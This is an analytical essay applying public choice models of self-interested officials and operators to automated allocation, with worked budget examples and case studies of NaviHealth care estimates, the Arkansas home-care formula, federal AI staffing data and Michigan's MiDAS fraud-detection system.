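# AI-driven allocation when the people running it are self-interested: public choice models and the evidence

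## The self-interest assumption and the automated systems it is applied to

Public choice is the study of politics and government on the assumption that officials, politicians and lobbyists pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do. Economists developed the field in the decades after the Second World War and applied it to budgets, tariffs and regulation. Governments and firms now automate many similar decisions, using scores, rules or trained models to determine who gets home care, a public contract, an advertising slot or a job interview. The term AI-driven allocation covers all of these, whether a programmer wrote the rule by hand or a machine learned it from data. The person, agency or firm that chooses, sets up and runs a system is its operator, and public choice theorists ask what the operator stands to gain.

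Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news outlet STAT, described one such decision. Walter, a nursing home patient, was covered by Medicare Advantage, the programme in which the US government pays private insurers a largely fixed sum for each member. An algorithm from the company NaviHealth estimated that he would need 16.6 days in the home. NaviHealth's staff referred to the estimate repeatedly. Two days before the insurer's side denied payment, one of its medical directors cited it again in asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria.

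If the estimate had come from a researcher with no stake in the bill, it might still be wrong, but one would expect errors in both directions, with some patients leaving too early and others staying too long. If the people behind the estimate keep part of the savings from shorter stays, they have good reason to look for patients who got too many days and little reason to look for those who got too few, even if the calculation is the same. Insurers did have such a stake. UnitedHealth Group, itself a large Medicare Advantage insurer, owned NaviHealth, and Elevance, Cigna and CVS Health had all bought similar tools. It is much harder to establish whether anyone acted on that stake.

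### What the founders assumed

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the assumption its classic defence in *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They reduced it to the claim that the average person, facing a real choice, will take more rather than less. They wrote that their theory could explain "only some undetermined fraction of collective action", and they declined to pass moral judgement on self-interested people. Buchanan makes a weaker assumption in his 1986 Nobel lecture, in a passage reprinted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2017). There, income, wealth or position must matter to the person choosing, but need not outweigh everything else.

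Buchanan and Tullock were criticizing mid-century welfare economists, who habitually measured real markets against an ideal, listed the failures, and prescribed government action to fix them. Buchanan (2003) complained in *Politics Without Romance* that these economists simply presumed the fix would work, and so compared actual markets with an imaginary politics. In their models, a benevolent planner carries out the fix, knows what is best for everyone, and wants nothing else. Buchanan and Tullock found no one who had explained why a person should "shift his psychological and moral gears" on moving from private business to public office.

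In a 2026 introduction to public choice for Econlib, Michael Munger argues that people have mixed motives in both markets and government, so if they behave differently in the two places, the reason probably lies in the rules. A shopper bears the consequences of a purchase, while a voter almost never decides an election and so has little reason to study the tax code. A bureaucrat gets only weak signals of profit and loss but has strong reasons to protect budget, staff and discretion.

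Research on algorithmic allocation keeps some of the planner's outlook. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, traces the field's usual objectives, such as the greatest total welfare or the best outcome for the worst off, to economics and computer science. Das wants designers to ask which outcomes are desirable, how to predict them, how to optimise within limits of fairness, and what incentives the system creates. One of his examples of incentives is that applicants for homelessness services may misreport personal details to get a better score, with audits as a deterrent. A public choice theorist would also suspect whoever designed the score of acting in their own interest.

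*Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985) defends assuming self-interest even in people who may be honest, using the example of a client having a house built. The client checks the builder's reputation and decides the builder is trustworthy, but still has a lawyer draft the contract as though the builder were a rogue, because the contract exists to cover the possibility of fraud. Two centuries earlier, David Hume had similarly advised designers of constitutions to suppose every man a knave.

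Brennan and Buchanan also argue that modelling the average monopolist underestimates the harm monopolists do. If half of all monopolists charge the full monopoly price and the other half, out of public spirit, charge the competitive price, the average price is halfway between the two. With a linear demand curve, the loss to society is W = ½s(q − c)², where q is actual output, c is competitive output and s is the steepness of the demand curve. At the average price, the shortfall in output is half as large, so the estimated loss is a quarter of the full monopoly loss. The true average loss is half of the full loss, because half the monopolists cause all of it. The analyst therefore underestimates the loss by a factor of two, and this kind of error always favours too few safeguards. The same argument applies to any operator whose worst conduct does disproportionate harm, which seems to describe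 someone deciding on thousands of people's medical care at once.

Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge that rules tight enough to stop a knave also restrict a far-sighted official.

A bigger limitation is that the builder argument gives a reason to write a contract but no evidence that the builder cheated. Anyone who wants to use self-interest to explain a particular bad outcome has to show more. The theory also has a well-known weakness, which is that its defenders can redescribe what people want whenever the facts don't fit. Brennan and Buchanan admit this and list some awkward facts, including that people vote in huge electorates and volunteer to defend their country. Buchanan and Tullock had already argued that the theory yields no measurable predictions if "interest" can mean anything, and that it becomes testable when interest means measurable economic position. So the investigator has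 to name the operator's gain, in money, jobs, votes or power, before looking at what the operator did.

### Principals, agents and three places to interfere

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes an agent whose actions affect another person, the principal. A patient, for example, is a principal and the physician is the agent. The patient goes to the physician because the physician knows more, and for the same reason cannot tell whether the physician tried as hard as possible. Arrow calls this hidden action. With hidden information, the principal can see what the agent did but does not know enough to judge whether it was right. Walter's 16.6 days is a case of hidden information, because everyone could read the number but hardly anyone outside the company could judge it.

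Automated allocation usually involves a chain of these relationships. A legislature relies on an agency, the agency relies on a software vendor, and the applicant relies on all three without having chosen any of them. Competition for the vendor's contract may not help. Brennan and Buchanan point out that when a government auctions a monopoly, the highest bidders will include whoever plans to exploit it most fully. However, Arrow observed that physicians' fees do not depend on how patients fare, although agency theory recommends that they should. Professional ethics and reputation do much to constrain physicians instead, so a self-interested agent with a badly designed contract will not necessarily misbehave.

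An operator who wants to profit from an allocation system can interfere with its objective, the data it receives, or what people do with its output.

Das, drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, describes institutions that give a scarce resource to those in greatest need, to those who will be best off afterwards, or to those who will gain most from it. Waiting lists for organs put the sickest patients first, even where transplanting less sick patients earlier might produce better results overall. Selective public schools take children who are already gifted, and emergency medics treat the people whom treatment will help most. Because all of these objectives are respectable, it is easy for an institution to choose the one that serves its own interests. A housing charity whose grant depends on how many clients are still housed after a year benefits from favouring clients who would have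 coped anyway, and it can give a principled reason for doing so.

Choices about the data are less visible. Someone decides which records count, how far back they go and whose account to accept. A model trained on a history in which insurers cut many patients' stays short will predict short stays, even if nobody told it to save money.

The operator also chooses how to use the output. An estimate of 16.6 days from the same software can help a nurse plan a discharge or serve as grounds for stopping payment. Operators decide where the cut-off lies, whether staff may overrule the estimate and how hard it is to appeal, and an auditor who reads only the code will not see these choices.

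### Hand-written rules and learned models

Several of the best-documented systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning, including those behind the automated debt claims in Michigan and Australia and the home care cuts in Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help disabled people got each week through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state then switched to a formula for about 8,000 recipients, the Associated Press (2018) reported. Software sorted each person into a category that determined their hours. In the ARChoices programme, 47% of participants lost hours, according to *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers brought the suit. After a three-day trial, a federal judge ordered the state to restore one client's hours until it explained in writing why it had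 cut them.

That episode did not require a neural network, but machine learning adds scale, opacity and finer prediction. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, argues that the most immediate worries about machine intelligence will concern how bureaucracies and markets use it, since it amplifies powers they already have. People have long complained that both are opaque, including applicants waiting on an immigration office or a security clearance. Danzig suggests supervising a learning system much as one supervises a junior official, with probation, audits and the possibility of removal, because a single test before launch cannot cover a system that keeps changing.

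Finer prediction can add to what a self-interested operator already gains, as one of Arrow's examples shows. A monopoly utility has some customers who value its service highly and others who value it less, but it cannot tell them apart. If it tries to charge the first group the full value of the service, they take the cheaper package meant for the second. To stop them switching, the utility has to leave them some of the benefit. Once it can identify each customer, it can charge every one of them the full value. A good predictive model gives an operator roughly the same ability.

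### Four models and what would count against them

Public choice and related fields offer four main models of a self-interested operator or overseer. In the table, capture means that a rule-maker or overseer comes to serve the interests of those it is supposed to oversee. Slack is money an agency receives beyond what its output costs. The reversion point is what happens if a proposal fails.

| Model | Who is self-interested | Predicted distortion | Check | Evidence against the model |
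|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-maximising bureau | Agency heads who want the largest budget the funder will accept | Too much output, or slack; the agency uses automation to grow | Rival suppliers; independent cost figures for the funder | The agency, under no outside pressure, adopts a system that shrinks its budget |
| Agenda setter | Whoever writes the proposals that others may only accept or reject | Proposals as close to the setter's wishes as the others will tolerate, especially when rejection would hurt them | A right to amend; a milder reversion point | Proposals stay the same when the reversion point changes or amendment becomes possible |
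| Capture | Overseers, and the firms that court them | Narrow rules and weak enforcement | Independent auditors; public data; a right for affected people to sue | The overseer imposes and enforces costly rules that the firms opposed |
| Profit-seeking mechanism operator | The firm running an auction or matching system | Secret departures from the announced rules | A credible mechanism, whose operator gains nothing by cheating; outside access to records | Records show that the firm kept to its rules when undetectable cheating would have paid |

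These predictions can conflict. A budget-maximising agency has no obvious reason to cut home care, since smaller caseloads tend to mean smaller appropriations. Explaining the Arkansas cuts by self-interest would require a different reward, perhaps a governor who promotes officials for saving money, and evidence that the reward existed.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which applies public choice to a possible AI regulator, stresses that capture needs no corruption for firms to shape rules to suit themselves. The usual explanation, which Munger repeats, is that a few firms gain a great deal while millions of people each lose too little to organise. This does not fit allocation systems well, because the people harmed can lose a lot. Some of the Arkansas clients lost the help they needed to wash and dress. They struggled to organise because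 they were ill, poor and unknown to one another, and it took a legal aid office to bring the matter to court.

### Error, haste, weak capacity and sincere belief

A bad outcome that suits the operator does not show that the operator wanted it. Four other causes can produce the same result, and each leaves somewhat different evidence.

Error is the most common alternative explanation to self-interest. During the Arkansas trial, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithms, found mistakes in the state's software. Honest mistakes should hurt operators about as often as they help, and operators should fix them once they learn of them. Whether they fix them is the better test, because complaints come only from people who lost out, so an outsider will hear of errors in one direction whatever the true balance. An operator who knowingly leaves a profitable mistake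 in place is no longer making an honest one, even if it began innocently.

In 2018 a state judge barred the Arkansas formula because the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. An agency might skip the notice because it was rushing to meet a deadline or because it wanted to avoid scrutiny, and the omission alone doesn't show which. It helps to know whether the agency also skipped steps that would have worked in its own favour, and whether it went back to the skipped steps once the deadline had passed.

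An agency with weak capacity may not understand the automated system it has bought. If so, it will struggle to explain its decisions to anyone, including its own managers, and its explanations should improve when it gets better staff. Weak capacity is a less likely cause if the agency can explain its decisions to its funders but not to its applicants.

Sincere belief is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Buchanan conceded that people in political roles may act partly on their own idea of the general interest. An official might sincerely think one formula is fairer than the varying judgement of many nurses. Belief and interest also tend to coincide, because people whose careers depend on a programme usually come to think well of it. The informative cases are those where the two conflict, and officials must either act on their beliefs at a personal loss or abandon them.

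Internal documents can sometimes provide evidence of motive that outcomes cannot. UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, according to Healthcare Dive's summary of a Senate investigation. That rise alone is consistent with either a profit motive or a sincere belief that the company had been approving too much care. In a July 2026 letter to the company, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that documents it had obtained indicated that insurers "sought ways to deny increasing shares of this expensive care". This is evidence about motive, but it comes from an investigator with a case to make, and it does not establish how much of the increase came from the algorithm and how much from the people using it.

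## Government agencies that want larger budgets

Civil servants do not keep the money they save their agency, so an economist who treats them as self-interested has to specify what they want. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), William Niskanen, then an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, assumed that they want the largest total budget they can get. He argued that salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage and the ease of running the agency all rise with the budget. The assumption also covers public-spirited officials, since they need money to make changes.

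The model also assumes that a legislature gives an agency one sum for a whole programme. A shopper who pays for each loaf of bread separately gains on the first loaves, because they are worth more to a hungry household than they cost. But an agency that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer for the entire programme can ask for everything the programme is worth to the legislature, which then gains nothing from it.

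### A worked example

Suppose an office processes benefit claims, and the legislature values Q processed claims at 100Q − Q². The value of each extra claim falls from 99 for the first to 61 for the twentieth and 1 for the fiftieth, and the legislature wants no more than fifty. Each claim costs 60 to process, and only the office knows this.

The legislature would do best with 20 claims, which are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, a gain of 400. A twenty-first claim would be worth 59 and cost 60. But the head of the office wants the largest budget, and the legislature will pay up to 100Q − Q² for Q claims. This covers the cost, 60Q, for up to 40 claims, so the office promises 40 and gets 2,400. It spends all the money on claims, so an auditor looking for waste would find none. However, the second twenty claims cost 1,200 and are worth only 800, and this loss of 400 cancels the gain on the first twenty.

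An AI system then cuts the cost of a claim from 60 to 40. The best output rises to 30 claims. The office could now cover the cost of 60, but it stops at 50, where the legislature's valuation peaks at 2,500. Fifty claims cost 2,000, so 500 of the budget is slack, which the head can spend on extra staff or a favourite project. The budget has risen by 100 although each claim costs a third less. The legislature values the ten extra claims at 100, so the taxpayer has gained nothing.

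The saving disappears in two stages. As the unit cost falls from 60 to 50, the office uses the money to expand from 40 claims to 50. A further fall to 40 leaves 10 to spare on each of the 50 claims. In this second stage, a head who cares only about the size of the budget has no reason to want the software, because the budget is already as large as the legislature will allow. Niskanen concluded that new bureaus and those with rising costs would watch their costs closely, while older bureaus "couldn't care less". On this view, agencies with tight budgets automate in order to grow, and those with money to spare don't look for savings.

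Agencies with comfortable budgets might still buy AI. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), Niskanen extended the theory and concluded that most bureaus are too large and use too much capital. Such an agency could spend heavily on computing without lowering its costs.

### A director, an overseer and some software

Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, built a model of AI in government with two people in it, an agency director in Niskanen's mould and a political overseer such as a minister. The director tries to maximise

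U = B(N_L + N_H + θA) + αQ − C − P(A)

Here N_L is the number of routine workers, N_H the number of expert staff and A the amount of AI. B is the value to the director of running a larger organisation, which rises with size, but by less and less, since big agencies attract more audits and scrutiny. αQ is the director's concern for the service itself, and C is the cost of staff and technology. P(A) is the political and reputational damage from automating, which grows faster the more the agency automates.

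The parameter θ determines whether spending on AI helps to justify a budget. If θ is zero, the budget authorities count only staff, so an agency that replaces clerks with software looks smaller to them. If θ is positive, they see AI as a sign of modernisation, and buying it strengthens the case for more money. If one unit of AI does the work of two clerks, replacing them changes the agency's apparent size by θ − 2, so the agency looks bigger only if θ is above 2. Below that, a director who wants the agency to look bigger has a reason not to automate routine jobs, and the reasons to automate have to be lower costs or better service. The director has some reason to want savings because this model treats cost as a loss to the director, whereas Niskanen's official treats it only as a limit.

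The overseer maximises

U = βQ − γC − R(A) − L(ΔN)

where βQ is the electoral reward for better services and γC is the electoral penalty for spending. R(A) is resistance from unions, professional associations and civil liberties groups. L(ΔN) is the political cost of visible changes in staffing, and it applies in both directions, because voters may read hiring as waste and cuts as worse service. The overseer moves first, setting a budget, a ceiling on AI and minimum staff numbers. The director then chooses within those limits. AI replaces routine workers at a fixed rate and makes each expert more productive.

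Pieroni and Rossello Roig derive four propositions:

1. If the agency may cut routine staff, and its routine work has not yet reached the most it needs to do, more AI means fewer routine workers.
2. If the budget allows it and the number of experts is above the required minimum, more AI means more experts.
3. If job protection stops the agency from cutting routine staff while it adds experts, the median salary rises relative to the mean, provided the median falls within the range of routine pay.
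4. The overseer permits AI only if its first unit brings more political benefit than cost, or βQ_A − γC_A > R′(0) + L′(0), where Q_A and C_A are the effects of extra AI on output and cost. Adoption should therefore slow before elections and where unions are well organised.

The first two propositions depend mostly on what the model assumes AI does to each kind of work. A profit-maximizing company using the same technology would also employ fewer clerks and have more reason to hire experts, so seeing those changes in an agency would be little evidence of whether its director wanted a bigger budget. Pieroni and Rossello Roig also designed the production side of the model to reflect patterns they had already found in the data, so the model's fit with those data is not independent support for it.

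### Federal staffing from 2019 to 2024

The data are quarterly personnel records for US federal agencies, from early 2019 to late 2024. Each occupation has a fixed score, published by other researchers in 2021, for how far AI could in principle do or assist its tasks. An agency's exposure to AI is the average score across its staff. Pieroni and Rossello Roig compared quarterly changes in exposure with quarterly changes in the share of routine staff (administrative, clerical and blue-collar), the share of expert staff (professional and technical) and the ratio of median to mean salary. Standard errors are in brackets.

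| Outcome | Coefficient, fewest controls | Coefficient, all controls | Change when exposure rises by one standard deviation, all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine share of staff | −0.301 (0.030) | −0.198 (0.049) | −1.42 percentage points |
| Expert share of staff | 0.282 (0.027) | 0.208 (0.050) | +1.50 percentage points |
| Median salary ÷ mean salary | 0.193 (0.009) | 0.151 (0.046) | +0.0108 |

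These coefficients are precise, and they hold with a different index of exposure. The expert result is less robust, because it turns negative when "expert" means the top quarter of earners instead of people in professional and technical jobs.

None of this measures the use of AI. Since an occupation's score never changes, an agency's exposure can change only when its mix of occupations does. If analysts have higher scores than clerks, an agency that hired analysts and left clerical posts vacant would show rising exposure even if nobody there had ever opened an AI program. Pieroni and Rossello Roig write that their analysis "does not, and cannot, identify causal effects of AI technology deployment". It also doesn't test budget-seeking, which would require comparing what agencies received with what their work needed to cost. Personnel records don't contain the second figure.

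### Officials who want something other than size

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected in 1974 that officials would care about the part of the budget they can spend freely, meaning what remains after necessary costs. David Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* illustrates the same point with two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Bernie has $1 million and no duties, so most people would rather have his job.

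In the example, a head who wants slack maximises the gap between the legislature's valuation and the true cost. Before the AI system arrives, the gap is widest at 20 claims, with a budget of 1,600 and slack of 400. Afterwards it is widest at 30 claims, with a budget of 2,100 and slack of 900. Such an office does the right amount of work but overcharges for it. Unlike Niskanen's comfortable official, who has no use for further savings, this head gains by automating and keeping quiet about the results. Niskanen accepted the criticism in his 1975 article *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, which lists Migué and Bélanger among the critics who had influenced him most and gives the official a more complicated set of aims.

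Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, raised a more damaging objection in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), which treated an agency as a group of individuals rather than as one person. He argued that a bigger budget benefits each of them a little, so no individual has much reason to fight for it, and people do better by pursuing their own advancement. Senior officials have the most influence, but for them a large agency often means more staff to manage and more things to go wrong. In a 1991 book, Dunleavy argued that they would rather work in a small, elite office close to ministers and would happily pass routine operations to other bodies or contractors. He called this bureau-shaping.

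The bureau-shaping model predicts that senior officials would welcome software that replaced claims clerks, even if their budget shrank as a result. The federal pattern of fewer routine posts and more professional ones fits this model, but modernisation without self-interest would look much the same. The use of contractors is similarly ambiguous. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) found that, among AI uses whose developers agencies had disclosed, contractors were involved in building 72% of those in full operation but only about half of those not yet deployed. Senior officials may like to hand work off, but Brookings suggests instead that agencies can build a prototype themselves but struggle to run it at scale.

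Bureau-shaping poses a problem for public choice generally, because Niskanen and Dunleavy both start from self-interest but disagree about whether an official will accept a smaller budget. Self-interest alone does not settle the question, which also depends on the kind of agency, who makes the decision and what that person's next job is likely to be. Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, applied both theories to Australian federal budgets from 1982 to 1992 and noted that economists had made comparatively little effort to test either.

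### Legislatures that bargain

In Niskanen's model, the legislature tells the bureau the most it would pay for each level of output and then accepts whatever level the bureau picks. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, pointed out that the overproduction result requires the bureau to charge its funder the full value of every unit. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, kept the budget-maximising official but had a legislative committee pay a flat price per unit and decide how many units to buy.

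The outcome then depends on what the office knows. If it knows how many claims the committee would buy at each price, it asks for the price that brings in the most money. In the example, that price is 50. This doesn't cover the original cost of 60, so the office has to ask for 60, and the committee buys 20 claims. After AI cuts the cost to 40, the office can ask for 50, and the committee buys 25.

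Alternatively, the committee can keep its valuation secret and make the office state first how many claims it would process at each price. A head who wants the biggest budget and doesn't know what the committee will pay does best to promise as many claims as each price will cover, which reveals the office's true cost. The committee then buys 30 claims at 40 each.

The table gives the result for each kind of official and funder, before and after the AI system arrives.

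| Arrangement | Claims | Budget | Slack | Legislature's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-seeking head, passive legislature | 40 → 50 | 2,400 → 2,500 | 0 → 500 | 0 → 0 |
| Slack-seeking head, passive legislature | 20 → 30 | 1,600 → 2,100 | 400 → 900 | 0 → 0 |
| Budget-seeking head, committee pays per claim, head knows its demand | 20 → 25 | 1,200 → 1,250 | 0 → 250 | 400 → 625 |
| Budget-seeking head, committee pays per claim and hides its demand | 20 → 30 | 1,200 → 1,200 | 0 → 0 | 400 → 900 |

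The official is equally greedy in the first, third and fourth rows, but the taxpayer's gain from the AI system ranges from nothing to 500, depending on how the legislature buys.

Niskanen's answer was that legislators who want a service tend to join the committee that oversees it, and that committee presents the whole legislature with a single proposal to accept or reject. In Miller and Moe's analysis, a bureau does reach Niskanen's output if the committee is very keen, a typical legislator holds the deciding vote, and the bureau knows their demand. But if a service matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest, the deciding legislator refuses to pay for much of it, and the agency produces too little. That seems to describe home care for disabled people in Arkansas better than overproduction does. Studies of the US Congress had also tended to describe its appropriations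 committees as frugal. Niskanen (1996) called the general framework of his 1971 book clearly incomplete.

### Evidence on what officials want and what they get

Niskanen proposed testing the model by comparing bureaus with private firms that do similar work, such as the Social Security Administration with insurance companies, or public hospitals with private ones. He conceded this would be difficult because the threat of competition might already be restraining the bureau and some private firms behave like bureaus. The Department of Defense has no private counterpart.

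Blais and Dion's *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), the main collection of evidence, has separate chapters on how officials vote, what they believe, what their unions obtain and how budgets grow. These questions need separate evidence because officials can want money they never get, and budgets can grow for reasons unrelated to officials. Kiewiet's chapter on budgets, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (1991), cites Thomas Borcherding's estimate that rising public demand explains only about half of the growth of the public sector. Budget-seeking by officials could explain some of the rest, but so could pressure from contractors or errors in measuring demand.

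Evidence on what officials want is more direct, and mostly unfavourable to Niskanen. The trade magazine Government Executive (2002) reported on a 1996 survey in which the political scientist Julie Dolan compared senior US federal executives with the general public. The executives wanted less spending than the public did on 13 of 15 programmes. On Social Security, 47% of the public wanted an increase, compared with fewer than 10% of the executives. The survey is evidence against the idea that officials favour big government in general. It is weaker evidence against Niskanen's claim, which is about each official's own agency. An executive at the Pentagon, for example, has no stake in a larger Social Security budget.

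Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, judged that most tests since 1971 had shown that the model had limited validity. Burke studied the heads of US state agencies and argued that self-interest did not adequately describe what they wanted from a budget. This fits research on public service motivation, the idea that people go into government partly out of commitment to the public interest. Pieroni and Rossello Roig make some allowance for this motivation through the term αQ.

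Niskanen's reply was already part of the original assumption, because a dedicated official also needs money. This is a fair defence of the model's predictions about budgets, but it makes those predictions poor evidence of selfishness. Given a cheaper tool, both a dedicated official and a budget-maximiser will want to use the savings to help more people. They should differ in what they tell the funder, because an official who wants the public to benefit has much less reason to hide that a claim now costs 40.

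### Checks, and where the savings go

If the legislature in the example knew that a claim cost 40, it could pay 1,200 for 30 claims and refuse to pay 2,500 for 50. Niskanen warned that an analyst cannot get this figure from the agency's past spending, which shows only what the funder was willing to pay. Someone has to estimate it from how the work is done and what the staff and equipment cost. A bureau has no incentive to help, or even to find out its own minimum cost. One of Niskanen's remedies was to change the incentive by cutting the pay of the top 5% of staff as the budget for a given output rises.

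AI makes independent cost figures harder to obtain. According to Brookings, US agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, and have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. If the cost of a task falls sharply in the meantime, the agency ends up with more money than it needs, even if no one lied to the legislature. Whether the agency reports the surplus is therefore better evidence of its motives than the surplus itself.

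Niskanen also wanted rival suppliers, either private contractors or several bureaus that could take over one another's work. Miller and Moe found that competition between public bureaus helps when the committee paying for the service wants about as much of it as the legislature does, but not when the committee is very keen on the service. Hiring a single private contractor can be worse than using the bureau. In the example, a profit-seeking contractor that knew the committee's demand would charge 70 per claim and process only 15, keeping 450 as profit and leaving the legislature a gain of 225. The bureau in the same position left it 625. An agency that replaces its own staff with one vendor's software, and cannot easily switch, may be making this trade.

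The third check is a funder who isn't naturally allied with the agency. For AI this probably means someone with no stake in adoption itself, because an overseer who treats AI projects as achievements in effect raises θ. Three successive US administrations have made federal AI adoption a priority. Agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, although clearer reporting rules account for some of that rise. Judging agencies by their number of projects rewards them for buying AI whether or not it lowers costs.

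There is very little evidence on whether agencies give AI savings back. Brookings' April 2026 review contains no figure for money saved through AI or returned to the Treasury. The closest thing to a mechanism for returning savings is the Technology Modernization Fund, a pool of federal money that has supported $51 million of AI-related projects. Agencies are generally expected to repay their awards from future savings or later appropriations, so an agency can repay without having saved anything. The money also goes back to the fund, not to taxpayers. Brookings reports that uncertainty about repayment may discourage agency leaders from applying, or from proposing projects at full scale. That uncertainty would deter officials who want to keep any savings as well as those who doubt there will be any.

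In 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency linked AI to cuts in the federal workforce. Brookings thinks this may have made agencies more reluctant to adopt labour-saving tools. The director's formula implies the same reluctance if directors expect to lose their staff and get no credit for the software.

These checks all work through the funder's control of the money. They do much less to restrain an agency that keeps the penalties it collects, since it can increase its income without asking a legislature for more money.

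## Automated debt claims in Michigan and Australia

From 2013 to 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency charged about 40,000 people with fraud, mostly without adequate evidence, and the agency more or less kept the penalties it imposed. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government made a very similar mistake with welfare payments on a much larger scale, but the money it recovered went into the general budget, not to the department sending the bills. If agencies claim too much because they keep the proceeds, the Australian department should have been more careful than Michigan's agency.

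### How MiDAS inferred fraud

The 2008 recession pushed unemployment in Michigan to 15.3%, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, state auditors had also found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

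In 2011 Governor Rick Snyder signed a bill that shortened unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for software to detect fraud, as Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* recounts. Three private companies built the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud claims, and in October 2013 it began using MiDAS to accuse people of fraud.

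The agency did not publish the system's rules, but lawyers for the accused pieced together two of them. One spread a worker's earnings evenly across the quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before he lost his job at the start of February and claimed benefits. The agency divided his earnings by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 a week, even in the weeks when he said he was out of work.

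Under the other rule, if an employer's account differed from the claimant's, MiDAS treated the employer's as true and the difference as deliberate fraud. Carmelita Colvin's employer, a cleaning company, reported that she had quit. Colvin said the company had suspended her and never called her back. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer acknowledged that it had relied on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

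The procedure made it easy for people to lose by default. MiDAS sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that most people checked only while they were receiving benefits, and gave them 10 days to reply. A letter then announced the fraud charge, and 30 days later the agency could start taking wages and tax refunds. MiDAS searched records going back six years, so many letters went to old addresses. State auditors found that about 90% of the roughly 260,000 calls made to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of his supposed fraud when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. By the time he reached someone by phone, his 30 days had passed.

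### What the error rates measure

Published estimates of how often MiDAS was wrong vary, largely because they cover different cases. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies an error rate of 93% to more than 60,000 fraud determinations, but the agency found that rate in a review of only about 22,000 decisions that the computer had made alone. It carried out the review in 2016 under pressure from the Michigan congressman Sander Levin. Robert Charette, writing in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, gave a figure of 85% for all of the roughly 40,000 decisions that the computer made alone.

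| Decisions covered | Share reversed |
|---|---|
| Computer alone, the 22,000 or so reviewed in 2016 | 93% |
| Computer alone, all of them | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, the 14,454 reviewed by May 2017 | 47.5% |
| Some staff involvement, as Undark reports it | 44% |
| All decisions together | about two-thirds |

A reversal does not always mean that the person was innocent. In 72% of the reversals announced in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the original finding depended on averaging wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor had disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly wage breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of the claimants may well have worked while claiming. The error rates therefore show how often the agency lacked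 proper evidence, which is a serious failure when the accusation is fraud.

These figures also show that software was only part of the problem. Employees had also been averaging wages, and nearly half the findings they took part in were overturned. The rate was about twice as high for cases that no employee looked at, though part of that gap may come from differences in the kinds of cases that reached the staff.

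### What a wrongful notice was worth to the agency

Michigan's penalty for unemployment fraud was 400% of the overpayment, by far the highest in the country. Claimants also had to repay the benefits with interest, so a $1,000 overpayment became a debt of $5,000 plus interest.

Suppose that a fifth of the people who receive a wrongful notice pay the penalty, $4,000 on average, without contesting it, and that the agency gets nothing from the rest. Each wrongful notice then brings in an average of $800, and a computer can send one for almost nothing. If an investigator checked the file first and found no fraud, the agency would lose the $800 and also pay for the investigator's time. The agency therefore gains financially from accurate screening only if wrongful notices cost it something.

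Contested cases could impose that cost on the agency. With four contests for every payment, the agency would break even if each contest cost $1,000 to handle. After the scandal, legislators cut the penalty to 100%. On the same assumptions, a wrongful notice would then bring in $200, and a handling cost of $250 per contest would cancel the gain. But the procedure kept contests rare, because people who never saw the letter could not dispute it.

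Some actual figures resemble those in the example. Kohl reports that the state's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year of MiDAS starting. The agency later said it had repaid $21 million after reversing about two-thirds of its fraud findings. If there were 60,000 findings, it repaid about $525 per reversal.

The agency gained much less from cases in which staff had taken part. By May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 of these cases but owed a refund in only 13% of them, and had paid back $722,093, or about $105 per reversal. In many cases it had never collected any of the penalty. Most of the money presumably came from decisions the computer made alone.

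The fund's growth shows that over-claiming raised money, but it is weaker evidence that anyone over-claimed for that reason. Carr lists raising revenue among the system's aims, alongside efficiency and less fraud. But Kohl describes the fund as the state's, and managers gain from a full fund only to the extent that they can spend it. The agency had also gone more than three years without collecting penalties, and an agency intent on collecting them would probably not have waited for auditors to complain. MiDAS changed the cost of making a claim, and the auditors' criticism had given managers a reason to make more.

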